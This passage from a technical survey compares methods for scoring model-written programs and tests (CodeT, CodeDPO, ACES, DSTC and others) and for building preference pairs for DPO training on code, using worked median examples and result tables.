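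RobustTests has the most informative breakdown. With the new tests but without the special selection of diverse tests, the score was 66.8%. Selecting 40 diverse tests from the old suite, without writing any new ones, gave 66.9%. Choosing well among existing tests therefore helped as much as adding tests, and the two together gave 67.8%. Without the validator, the score fell to 66.0%, which removes three quarters of the gain. (These figures use the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The full method also gives a small reward for passing some of the tests, and reached 68.4%.)

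Chambon and colleagues found a different pattern. The added tests raised the three models' scores by 1.6 to 3.2 points on the researchers' own 302 test problems, which they scored with the augmented suites, but all three scores fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points on LiveCodeBench. The researchers estimated the variation between training runs on their own problems. There, a difference between two single runs of the 7B model has to exceed about 2 points to be significant, and the gain of 3.2 does. They give no such estimate for LiveCodeBench, where the falls could easily be noise. The models may have learned to handle the kinds of input that the new generators produce, without this carrying over to other problems.

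Better tests probably help reinforcement learning, but typically by a few points at most. An effect this small can go undetected in a single run. The added tests in the SWE-Gym audit similarly made no detectable difference.

None of the five groups trained with DPO. In the closest experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to 4,989 problems, one per problem. The model scored 36.0% after training on answers that passed HardTests, 34.0% after training on answers that failed, and 32.8% after training on randomly chosen answers, all below the original model's 38.5%. Random answers include both passing and failing ones and should have led to a score between the other two, so differences of a point or two here mean little. The experiment also compares passing and failing answers under one test suite rather than labels from two suites. An experiment could measure the effect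 on DPO by labeling the same sampled programs with the old tests and with the new ones, then training on each set of pairs with several seeds.

### What the added tests do to the pairs

The pair-share formula at least shows how adding tests would change the labels. The rates come from the unfiltered results on 257 problems, where adding tests lowered the true positive rate from 99.99% to 89.98% and the false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order. In the last column, the chosen program passes all the old and new tests, and the rejected program fails at least one old test.

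| Solve rate | Old tests | Old and new tests | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| 20% | 75.1% | 89.1% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.4% |

The new tests more than double the share of correctly ordered pairs on hard problems, but they make the labels much worse on easy problems, where false negatives do more harm than false positives. At a solve rate of 80%, about 29% of the pairs consist of two correct programs. With these error rates, the added tests help only if the solve rate is below about 43%.

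Filtering out the worst-affected problems reduces the damage. On 34 of the 257 problems, the share of correct solutions rejected was over 25 percentage points higher with the new tests than with the old ones. These problems account for more than half of the total loss, so without them the average true positive rate would be at least 94.5%. If the false positive rate stayed the same, 81% of the pairs on the easy problem would be in the right order, which is still worse than with the old tests alone.

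The mixed rule works better because a new test that wrongly fails a correct program can no longer make it a rejected example. The program is only excluded from the candidates for "chosen". The rule depends on the old tests rarely failing correct programs, which is true here because of how the researchers selected the solutions. Across CodeContests as a whole, the old tests fail about 15% of correct submissions, so anyone applying the rule there would first have to repair or drop the worst test suites.

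Under this rule, programs that pass the old tests but fail the new ones get no label, even though some contain the subtle bugs that are most important for a model to learn to avoid. A pipeline could recover these programs by checking the test that each one fails. If the input is legal and several independent solutions give the same output, the pipeline can safely label the program as rejected.

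## Scoring programs and generated tests by mutual agreement

The checks so far rely on something trusted, such as a reference solution or submissions known to be right or wrong. Many training problems come with neither. For CodeDPO, a model wrote the problems from snippets of open-source code, so a model also had to write the programs and tests.

When a generated program fails a generated test, at least one of them is wrong, but the result doesn't show which. Judging either one requires a correct example of the other. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a circular dependency. ACES and two earlier methods get around it by running every program on every test and calculating an agreement score from the pattern of passes. All three rely on the assumption that correct programs agree with each other and with correct tests, while wrong programs go wrong in different ways.

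### CodeT: groups of programs that pass the same tests

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, where the task is to square a number, two programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3, and a third passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5. The scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks a program from the first group, even though the third program passes more tests.

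In practice, they use the square root of the number of programs, because they consider passing more tests better evidence than having more programs that behave alike. The scores in the example then become 4.2 and 4.

The method assumes that the model writes programs and tests independently of each other, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same set of tests.

Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. The table shows how often the selected program was correct, for two OpenAI models of the time:

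| How the program was selected | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Largest group | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| Most tests passed | 29.9% | 58.4% |
| Both combined (CodeT) | 44.5% | 65.8% |

For the weaker model, picking the program that passed the most tests was worse than not selecting. In one problem, programs must determine whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six programs only checked whether there was any withdrawal, and they passed 255 of the generated tests, while the 79 correct programs passed 248. Counting only tests favors the wrong programs, but when group size also counts toward the score, the larger size of the correct group outweighs the difference.

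### CodeDPO: repeated score updates

CodeT counts every test equally. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that a test is more reliable if more programs pass it, and that a program is more likely to be correct if it passes more reliable tests. Their algorithm borrows from PageRank, which ranks web pages by the pages that link to them.

For each problem, a model writes 15 programs and 15 tests. All of them start with a score of 1, and each round updates the scores as follows:

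new program score = (1 − d) × old program score + d × (sum of the old scores of the tests it passes)

new test score = (1 − d) × old test score + d × (sum of the old scores of the programs that pass it)

The damping factor d is 0.85, and there are ten rounds.

The median function can serve as an example. Programs A and B are correct. Program C sorts the list but returns the upper of the two middle values if the length is even. Program D never sorts. The model also wrote four tests, two of them with wrong expected answers:

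| Program | Test 1: 3, 1, 2 → 2 | Test 2: 4, 1, 3, 2 → 2.5 | Test 3: 8, 2, 6, 4 → 6 (should be 5) | Test 4: 5, 9, 1 → 9 (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| D | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Programs A, B and C each pass two tests, so counting cannot separate them. In the first round, all the old scores are 1:

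- A, B and C each get 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.85, and D gets 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.
- Test 1 gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 3 = 2.70, test 2 gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.85, and tests 3 and 4 get 1 each.

In the second round, the tests no longer count equally:

- A and B each get 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × (2.70 + 1.85) = 4.15.
- C gets 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × (2.70 + 1) = 3.42.
- D stays at 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.
- The tests get 5.12, 3.42, 1.72 and 1.

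A and B are now ahead of C, because two programs support test 2 and only one supports test 3.

The example in Zhang and colleagues' figure doesn't follow from this formula. With d set to 0.5, the first program's score in the figure rises from 1 to 1.75 and then to 2.6875, but the printed formula gives 1.5 and 2.0. The values differ because the code in their appendix updates the test scores first and then uses them to update the program scores in the same round. On the median example, that order gives 15.17 for A and B, 11.53 for C and 1 for D after two rounds, so the ranking is the same.

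The update never scales the scores back down. After ten rounds of the printed formula, A and B have more than 1,000 points each, C has about 73% as many, and D still has 1. D and test 4 support only each other, so their scores never rise. The update therefore increasingly favors the largest cluster of programs and tests that support each other, whether or not those programs and tests are correct.

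### Evidence for CodeDPO

Zhang and colleagues first compared three ways of ranking programs with the programs' true accuracy on HumanEval, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They then built training pairs with each method, and also from programs picked at random. The last two columns give the share of HumanEval problems that two models solved after training:

| How the pairs were ordered | Rank correlation | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | Phi-2 |
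|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.5% | 48.8% |
| At random | – | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Passing every generated test or not | 0.61 | 34.8% | 49.4% |
| Number of tests passed | 0.77 | 37.2% | 50.6% |
| CodeDPO score | 0.86 | 42.1% | 57.3% |

Better rankings led to better models, and random ordering did serious harm. Requiring a program to pass every test works poorly because a single wrong test fails every correct program.

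These are small models from late 2023. On DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, CodeDPO and counting differ by only eight of HumanEval's 164 problems, and none of the scores include a measure of variation between training runs. Much of the improvement comes from learning from a stronger model, DeepSeekCoder-v2, which wrote the programs. Fine-tuning DeepSeekCoder-1.3B only on the best program for each problem, with no rejected programs, already raised its score to 39.0%.

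Another comparison used the 6.7-billion-parameter MagiCoder-S-DS and included CodeT's product of programs and tests. The model solved 73.2% of HumanEval before training. It solved 76.2% after training on CodeT's ordering, 78.7% on the ordering from counting and 83.5% on CodeDPO's. Zhang and colleagues think CodeT needs more than 15 programs, because small samples leave only a few programs in each group. CodeDPO's rank correlation rose from 0.74 with 5 samples to 0.86 with 15, and was still 0.86 with 50.

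### ACES: leaving out one test at a time

Sun and colleagues judge a test by how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones, rather than by whether its expected answer is right. They measure this with a − b, where a is the test's true positive rate and b is its false positive rate. This is Youden's index again, applied to a single test. A test that every program passes has an index of 0 even though it is correct. A test with a negative index is misleading, because wrong programs pass it more often than correct ones.

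Nobody can calculate a − b without knowing which programs are correct, so the method estimates it from the other tests:

1. Set one test aside.
2. Count how many of the remaining tests each program passes.
3. Compare every program that passes the set-aside test with every program that fails it. The test's leave-one-out AUC is the share of these comparisons in which the passing program has the higher count, with ties counting as half.
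4. Repeat this for every test.

An AUC above ½ means the test agrees with the others. To weight a test, the simpler version of the method, ACES-C, subtracts ½ from its AUC, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by q(1 − q), where q is the share of programs that pass the test. A program's score is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes.

The theorem behind this uses the solve rate p and the quality of the other tests, R. R is the chance that a random correct program passes more of them than a random wrong program, with ties counting as half. Then

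expected AUC − ½ = p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) × (R − ½) × (a − b)

The proof uses the same reasoning as the earlier table of pairs. It compares a program that passes the test with one that fails it. The other tests rank the passing program higher with probability R if only that program is correct, 1 − R if only the failing program is correct, and ½ if both are correct or both are wrong. The expected AUC is therefore ½ + (R − ½)D, where D is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed pairs and equals p(1 − p)(a − b) / (q(1 − q)).

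Multiplying by q(1 − q) cancels the denominator. If R is about the same for every test, the weights are then proportional to a − b, apart from chance variation.

The result depends on two conditions. First, among correct programs, and separately among wrong ones, results on different tests must be independent. Wrong programs with the same bug violate this. Second, R must be above ½, so the other tests must on the whole rank correct programs above wrong ones. Sun and colleagues prove that this second condition holds if the average of a − b over m tests is greater than 2√(ln 2 / m). The threshold is 0.07 for 500 tests but 0.43 for the 15 tests that CodeDPO uses. On the first median table, which has four tests, every AUC is ½ or lower, so ACES-C gives every test a weight of zero.

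A second version, ACES-O, starts from equal weights and adjusts them step by step, recalculating the AUCs with the current weights each time. Sun and colleagues compare the two versions on a constructed example of eight programs and ten tests, four of them strongly misleading. ACES-C gives weight to only two of the six useful tests and ranks a wrong program above one of the correct ones, whereas ACES-O finds all six useful tests and ranks the three correct programs first.

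The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct. For the first two columns, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, and the HumanEval programs had to pass the extended tests. The other columns are for LeetCode problems, which are harder, with programs and tests by three open models:

| Selection | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LeetCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | LeetCode, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B |
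|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.8% | 14.6% | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| Most tests passed | 69.5% | 68.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| CodeT | 67.9% | 71.9% | – | – | – |
| ACES-C | 71.3% | 71.2% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| ACES-O | 74.4% | 72.4% | 15.4% | 21.5% | 19.7% |

ACES-O did best on the easier problems and ACES-C on the harder ones. For two of the three models on LeetCode, choosing programs by how many tests they passed did worse than not selecting at all, so preference pairs ordered by this count are especially risky on hard problems. ACES-C is more practical for most pipelines because it takes about 9 milliseconds per problem and is nearly as accurate with only 20 programs.

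On MBPP, 26.3% of the tests were misleading, and about two thirds of these still received a positive weight. Most of the misclassified tests had an index near zero, so they did little harm. In a separate comparison, most of ACES-C's gain over counting came from giving better tests more weight, and removing the tests with an AUC of ½ or lower accounted for less than 30% of it.

### When most programs share the mistake

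All three methods fail when the same misunderstanding affects most of the programs and tests. Suppose the model usually thinks that the median of a list of even length is the upper of the two middle values. Only program A averages them, and only one test expects the average:

| Program | 4, 1, 3, 2 → 2.5 | 8, 2, 6, 4 → 6 (should be 5) | 7, 1, 5, 3 → 5 (should be 4) | 2, 9 → 9 (should be 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
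| A (correct) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B, C and D (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass |

Every method ranks the wrong programs first:

| Score | A | B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1 | 3 |
| CodeT, without the square root | 1 | 9 |
| CodeDPO after two rounds | 1 | 7.29 |
| ACES-C | 0 | 0.28 |

The theorem predicts the last row. The other tests rank the wrong programs higher, so R is below ½ and the sign of the result flips. The correct test has an AUC of 0 and gets no weight, while the three wrong tests each have an AUC of 1.

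The scores get worse with more rounds. After ten rounds, CodeDPO gives B, C and D about 20,600 points each and gives A 1 point. CodeDPO filters out pairs with close scores, but this gap is so large that it would keep a pair with B as the chosen program and A as the rejected one.

That pair is reversed. Reversing a pair normally takes two separate errors, but a test that expects the misread answer causes both, because it passes the programs that share the misreading and fails the correct program.

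Sampling more programs and tests does not help when a misreading of the problem is more common than the correct reading. On the tests where the two readings disagree, CodeT without the square root favors the correct programs if their share of all programs times the share of these tests they pass is larger than the same product for the misreading. When one model writes both the programs and the tests, each reading usually has a similar share of both, so CodeT favors the more common reading, and does so more reliably as the sample grows. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time can still produce good pairs if its other programs all fail differently, but not if 60% of them make the same mistake.

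On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked a wrong group first. Chen and colleagues attribute about 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested edge cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's misunderstanding of the problem. One description asks for the "sum(first index value, last index value)" of a list, meaning the first value plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. CodeT multiplies the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs, so the wrong group won by 276 to 274.

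In another problem, programs must check whether the length of a string is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly treated 1 as prime and passed 205 tests. Nine correct programs passed 222 tests, but their group was too small to get the top score.

Among MBPP problems with both correct and wrong sampled programs, Sun and colleagues found 52 on which the average test favored wrong programs or did not distinguish them from correct ones. ACES-C selected a correct program on 9 of these problems and ACES-O on 16.

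*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that a model's accuracy on its own tests can be up to 40% higher than on the true tests. When a correct solution supplied the expected outputs and the model only chose random inputs, the gap was at most 5%. This suggests that wrong expected outputs, which repeat the programs' own mistakes, are a larger problem than weak inputs.

Filtering the tests by agreement does not solve this. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's method to discard invalid generated tests, but if most programs are based on the same misreading of the task, the filter may keep tests based on that misreading and discard the correct ones.

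### Having a different model write the tests

A model should at least write the tests without seeing the programs. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the program whose fault was hardest to catch for each task. Tests written before any code caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

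*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same problem. When models were given buggy code, 3.8% of the tests they wrote confirmed the bug and 3.0% caught it.

Separating the two steps still leaves most of the faults undetected, partly because a model that misreads a description when writing programs tends to misread it again when writing tests. Using a different model for the tests may avoid this. Suppose 30% of the programs follow the correct reading and 60% follow one misreading. If the same model writes the tests in the same proportions, multiplying the share of programs by the share of tests gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the correct reading and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the misreading. If another model writes 60% of the tests correctly and only 20% with that misreading, the products are 0.18 and 0.12, so the correct programs score higher.

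Chen and colleagues gave four weaker models the tests written by code-davinci-002 instead of their own. On HumanEval, CodeT's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% for CodeGen and from 20.6% to 26.8% for InCoder, but by only 2 or 3 points for the two older OpenAI models. Because code-davinci-002 was both a different model and a better one, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either difference.

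Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of benchmark results and 42% in another, about twice the baseline rate or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so shared mistakes may persist as models improve.

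Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. They combined several programs by majority vote on each test and compared the improvement with what they would expect if the programs failed independently. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the expected improvement, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

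Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found similar overlap in 48 programs that AI agents from several companies wrote to the same specification for a missile-launch decision. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so using different models helps, but it cannot resolve ambiguity in the description.

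### Adding one trusted example

A small amount of trusted information can help more than agreement among many generated tests. In another experiment with code-davinci-002, Chen and colleagues added one example input and output to each problem description and discarded the programs that failed it. The table gives the share of problems for which the selected program was correct:

| Problems | No selection | CodeT | One example | One example, then CodeT |
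|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3% | 47.3% | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| APPS, interview | 6.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| APPS, competition | 2.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| CodeContests | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 9.6% |

On CodeContests, the single example was about three times as effective as CodeT, and adding CodeT afterwards did not improve results further. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the tests generated for CodeContests problems.

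If a problem has no example, a person can supply one. The pipeline finds an input on which the two highest-scoring groups give different answers, and the person decides which is right. In the second median table, deciding that the median of 2 and 9 is 5.5 rather than 9 would be enough to put A ahead of the other three programs.

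## Choosing pairs when the tests are unreliable

Once every program has a score, the pipeline still needs rules for which two programs to pair, how large a score difference to require, and what to do with problems that have no convincing pair. Strict rules produce more accurate labels but fewer of them.

Suppose a problem has 20 generated tests, two of which have wrong expected answers, and the model has written four programs:

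| Program | Tests passed | True state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Correct |
| 2 | 16 | Wrong on empty lists |
| 3 | 8 | Wrong on most inputs |
| 4 | 0 | Correct, but it needs a package that the sandbox lacks |

The common rules make very different pairs from these programs:

| Rule | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|
| Chosen passes every test, rejected fails at least one | None |
| Highest score against lowest | 1 over 4, a tie between correct programs |
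| Any difference in score | Six pairs: two in the right order, two tied, two reversed |
| Chosen above 80%, rejected above 0, lead of more than 40 points | 1 over 3, in the right order |

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the last rule to train a reward model, a separate model that scores programs. It excluded programs that pass no tests, since many of these fail only because of a small syntax error or a missing package. With 16 programs per question, 46,618 of the 87,149 questions (53%) gave at least one pair, for a total of about 300,000 pairs.

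The rule also discards the preference for program 1 over program 2, the only pair that compares a correct program with one that has the empty-list bug. CodeDPO's filter for close scores has the same drawback. Programs with subtle bugs score close to correct ones, so a large minimum gap removes many of the comparisons that would most help a fairly strong model.

### What a lead in the score can show

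Sun and colleagues measured how often a single generated test distinguishes a correct program from a wrong one. On HumanEval, the test favored the correct program in 22.6% of comparisons and the wrong one in 5.3%, and it gave both programs the same result in the rest. On MBPP, it favored the correct program in 30.7% and the wrong one in 10.2%. So when a single test gives the two programs different results, it favors the correct one about 81% of the time on HumanEval and 75% on MBPP.

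Larger leads are more convincing. Let u be the chance that a test favors the correct program and v the chance that it favors the wrong one. If the tests err independently, the odds that a program leading by k tests is the correct one are (u/v)ᵏ:

| Lead | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 test | 81% | 75% |
| 2 tests | 95% | 90% |
| 3 tests | 99% | 96% |

In practice, a lead is weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because tests based on the same misreading tend to be wrong together. The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two programs is correct. Two wrong programs can differ by many tests, as programs 2 and 3 do, so a minimum lead mainly prevents reversed pairs. To reduce the number of pairs in which both programs are wrong, a pipeline needs a minimum score for the chosen program. On hard problems, where such pairs are the most common error, the minimum score probably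 matters more than the minimum lead.

### Requiring a program to pass every test

The strictest minimum is a perfect score. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) combined this requirement with tests written by a stronger model. GPT-4 wrote a reference solution and a set of tests for each programming instruction, and *PLUM* kept the tests only if that solution passed them. Between 42% and 64% of the sets passed this check, depending on the source of the instructions, leaving an average of three to five tests per instruction.

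The model being trained then wrote 20 or 50 programs per instruction. The researchers removed programs that did not run, labeled those that passed every test as good and the others as bad, and dropped any instruction without a passing program. Dropping these instructions limits the damage from wrong expected answers, because an instruction whose tests contain them stays only if some program happens to give the same wrong answers.

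They trained with DPO on random pairs of good and bad programs, and also with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method that needs only a good or bad label on each single program. The table gives each model's average on HumanEval, MBPP and the extended versions of both, recalculated from the separate scores:

| Model | Before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
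| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

KTO did better than DPO on five of the six models, but it used every labeled program, while DPO used only a sample. When the researchers repeated the process with CodeContests problems, two of the models hardly changed, which they attribute to the difficulty of the problems. Faulty tests may also have contributed, because the original CodeContests tests reject many correct submissions.

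A perfect score is harder to demand when a weaker model writes its own tests. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, had Llama 3.1 8B write both programs and tests, and only 45% of the problems had a program that passed all of its tests. To use more of the data, they tried lower minimum scores for the chosen program, pairing it with a random program that scored lower. The table shows the share of benchmark problems solved after DPO:

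| Minimum score of the chosen program | Pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 38.6% | 24.9% |
| Above 0 | 25,525 | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Above 50% | 20,457 | 37.0% | 25.8% |
| Above 75% | 13,158 | 40.8% | 26.2% |
| All tests passed | 12,525 | 40.8% | 26.0% |

The loosest rule doubled the number of pairs and left the model worse than before DPO on both benchmarks. Relaxing the requirement from all tests to 75% of them made almost no difference, but it added only 5% more pairs. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences of a few tenths between the two strictest rules are not meaningful.

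### Lower thresholds for tests with many errors

In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose test inputs. The model in training then writes ten programs, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected one. Many of these expected outputs were wrong, so they could not require a perfect score.

When checked against a correct solution, 62.7% of the voted answers for the APPS training problems were right. That rose to 82.4% when GPT-4o wrote the voting programs instead. On average, a correct program fails more than a third of the weaker tests.

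They therefore accepted a pair if the chosen program passed at least half of the tests and led by more than 60 percentage points. The first condition has no effect, since a program with such a lead must pass more than 60% of the tests. With ten tests, the chosen program has to pass at least seven more than the rejected one. This margin tolerates scattered wrong answers, but not a misreading that most of the programs share.

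The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5 with DPO on pairs from APPS:

| Labels | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests supplied with APPS | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Voted tests | 16.8% | 24.2% |

The voted tests did slightly better, although more than a third of them were wrong. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of tests, about ten per problem compared with five in APPS. In a variant that also compared unfinished programs, cutting the voted tests to the original number lowered the scores from 17.4% and 23.4% to 14.8% and 21.1%, below the model's starting scores.

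The rules for choosing pairs also differed. With the supplied tests, the chosen program had to pass every test, but the rejected one needed to fail only one. With the voted tests, every pair had a wide gap in tests passed. That gap may explain some of the improvement, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of having more tests.

Two further rounds with more problems raised the scores to 19.1% and 24.3%, about the same as when the first round used GPT-4o's votes. The voted answers improved less, from 62.7% to 66.8% correct, and then stopped improving.

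### Which program to reject

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) describes pairing the highest-scoring program with the lowest-scoring one among those that compile, which gave 3,868 pairs. Rejecting the lowest-scoring program maximizes the score gap, but its score may come from a sandbox fault. Even when the program is wrong, it may be so bad that a model learns little from the comparison.

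The evidence does not favor using the lowest-scoring program as the rejected response. Lin and colleagues compared rejecting a random lower-scoring program, the lowest-scoring one, and the one midway between the lowest and the chosen program in the ranking. The trained models solved 40.8%, 39.0% and 38.6% of MBPP, respectively, and between 26.0% and 26.2% of LiveCodeBench. Outside code, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing the best response with the worst stops working well as the number of samples grows, and that rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score works better. Those scores came from a reward model, so the exact position may not carry over to tests.

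Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of rejected program whose labels are fairly reliable. The first was code that does not run. Using only such code as the rejected examples worked less well than using programs that failed tests, and it sometimes made the model worse. The second was correct programs altered to introduce faults, for example by swapping arguments or shifting a loop by one step. All four models trained with these programs ended 0.3 to 4.9 points below their starting averages. A reliable label therefore isn't enough, and the rejected program should also contain a mistake that the model makes by itself.

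### DSTC: choosing a test along with each program

In DSTC, Liu and colleagues select a test for each program in the pair and put the test into the training text. The method uses only programs and tests by the model in training:

1. Run every program on every test.
2. As the chosen program, take the one that passes the most tests.
3. As its test, take the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
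4. As the rejected program's test, take the easiest test that at least one program fails.
5. As the rejected program, take the one that passes the fewest tests among those that fail this easy test.
6. Join each program to its test with the sentence "The provided code should satisfy the following assertions".

The idea is that passing a hard test is good evidence for a program and failing an easy one is good evidence against it. If any step finds no candidate, DPO skips the problem, but KTO can still use the chosen program alone.

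The first median example shows how the rule works and how it can fail. Programs A and B are correct and pass two tests each. C also passes two, though it mishandles lists of even length, and D, which never sorts, passes one. If the tie goes to A, its hardest test is test 2, which only A and B pass. The easiest test is test 1, which only D fails. The resulting pair correctly ranks A with test 2 above D with test 1.

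If the tie goes to C, the hardest test it passes is test 3, which no other program passes because the test's expected answer is wrong. The chosen text would contain a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes. DSTC treats a test that few programs pass as demanding, while CodeDPO's score treats it as doubtful. The pass results alone cannot show which is right.

Putting each program and its test in the same text makes the label more reliable. The chosen text contains a program that passes the accompanying test, and the rejected text contains one that fails, whether or not the programs are correct. But if the chosen program is wrong and its test misses the bug, DPO still makes that program more likely.

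Liu and colleagues measured the pairs that StarCoder2-15B-Instruct produced, judging the programs with tests by the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They report the first three rows of this table, and the others follow from them:

| | Baseline pairs | DSTC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program correct | 45.1% | 51.9% |
| Rejected program correct | 23.1% | 16.7% |
| Right order | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Tied, both correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
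| Tied, both wrong | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Reversed | 4.2% | 1.7% |

When the chosen program is correct, the pair is either in the right order or a tie between correct programs. Subtracting 36.9 from 51.9 therefore gives 15.0% for these ties. The rejected program is correct in 16.7% of pairs, and taking away the same 15.0% leaves 1.7% reversed. (A sentence in the paper calls the 36.9% tied pairs, but the table defines it as the share in the right order. The tied share is 61.4%.)

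Among pairs with a real difference between the programs, 96% are ordered correctly with DSTC and 86% without it. DSTC is much less effective against ties, which still make up three in five pairs. Most ties are between two wrong programs, because on many problems the program that passes the most tests is wrong.

The next table shows the results after training. BigCodeBench is a benchmark of tasks that use many software libraries, and its Complete and Instruct versions describe the tasks differently.

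| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval, extended tests | MBPP | BigCodeBench Complete | BigCodeBench Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 62.2 | 75.2 | 45.1 | 37.6 |
| Plain DPO | 70.1 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 38.1 |
| DSTC with DPO | 74.4 | 66.5 | 76.4 | 47.5 | 37.9 |
| – without joining tests | 72.0 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 |
| – without the selection rule | 71.3 | 62.2 | 75.4 | 46.5 | 37.5 |
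| Plain KTO | 62.8 | 54.3 | 74.9 | 46.6 | 38.1 |
| DSTC with KTO | 73.8 | 66.5 | 75.9 | 47.1 | 38.9 |

On HumanEval, plain DPO and plain KTO both made the model worse, while DSTC improved it with either method. Compared with the plain methods, the model trained with DSTC solved seven more of the 164 problems under DPO and 18 more under KTO. On MBPP and BigCodeBench Instruct, plain DPO did slightly better than DSTC with DPO, so the advantage depends on the benchmark.

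Liu and colleagues conclude that both parts of DSTC are necessary. The evidence is stronger for the selection rule, since removing it lowered the score on the extended HumanEval tests by 4.3 points and lowered the other four scores too. Without the joined tests, the scores fell on HumanEval but rose slightly on MBPP and BigCodeBench Instruct. Liu and colleagues also applied DSTC to a DeepSeek-Coder model with 33 billion parameters, and its HumanEval score rose from 77.4 to 79.9. They give no plain DPO result for that model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from DSTC.

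### Labeling single functions

Since a failing program may be mostly correct, Nechnech and colleagues also label each function separately. A larger model rewrites a known correct solution as several functions and writes tests for each. The model in training then fills in the function bodies, and the pipeline tests each body by inserting it into the correct solution. Bugs elsewhere in the program therefore do not affect a function's result.

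The pipeline keeps a function's test only if the test passes on the correct solution and checks the function's output. About 83% of the functions had at least one such test. The others get no label of their own, so for them training uses only the verdict on the whole program. The pipeline also uses the function labels to choose among its eight candidates, preferring a passing program whose functions all pass and a failing program with both good and bad functions.

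Tests of a whole program and tests of its individual functions sometimes disagree. In one scheduling problem, a program passed the supplied tests although one function left the number of tasks out of a calculation, which gives wrong answers on some inputs. The function's own tests caught the bug. Function tests can also be the ones that miss a bug. In a problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only surviving test for a function used an empty input, so a wrong function got a good label.

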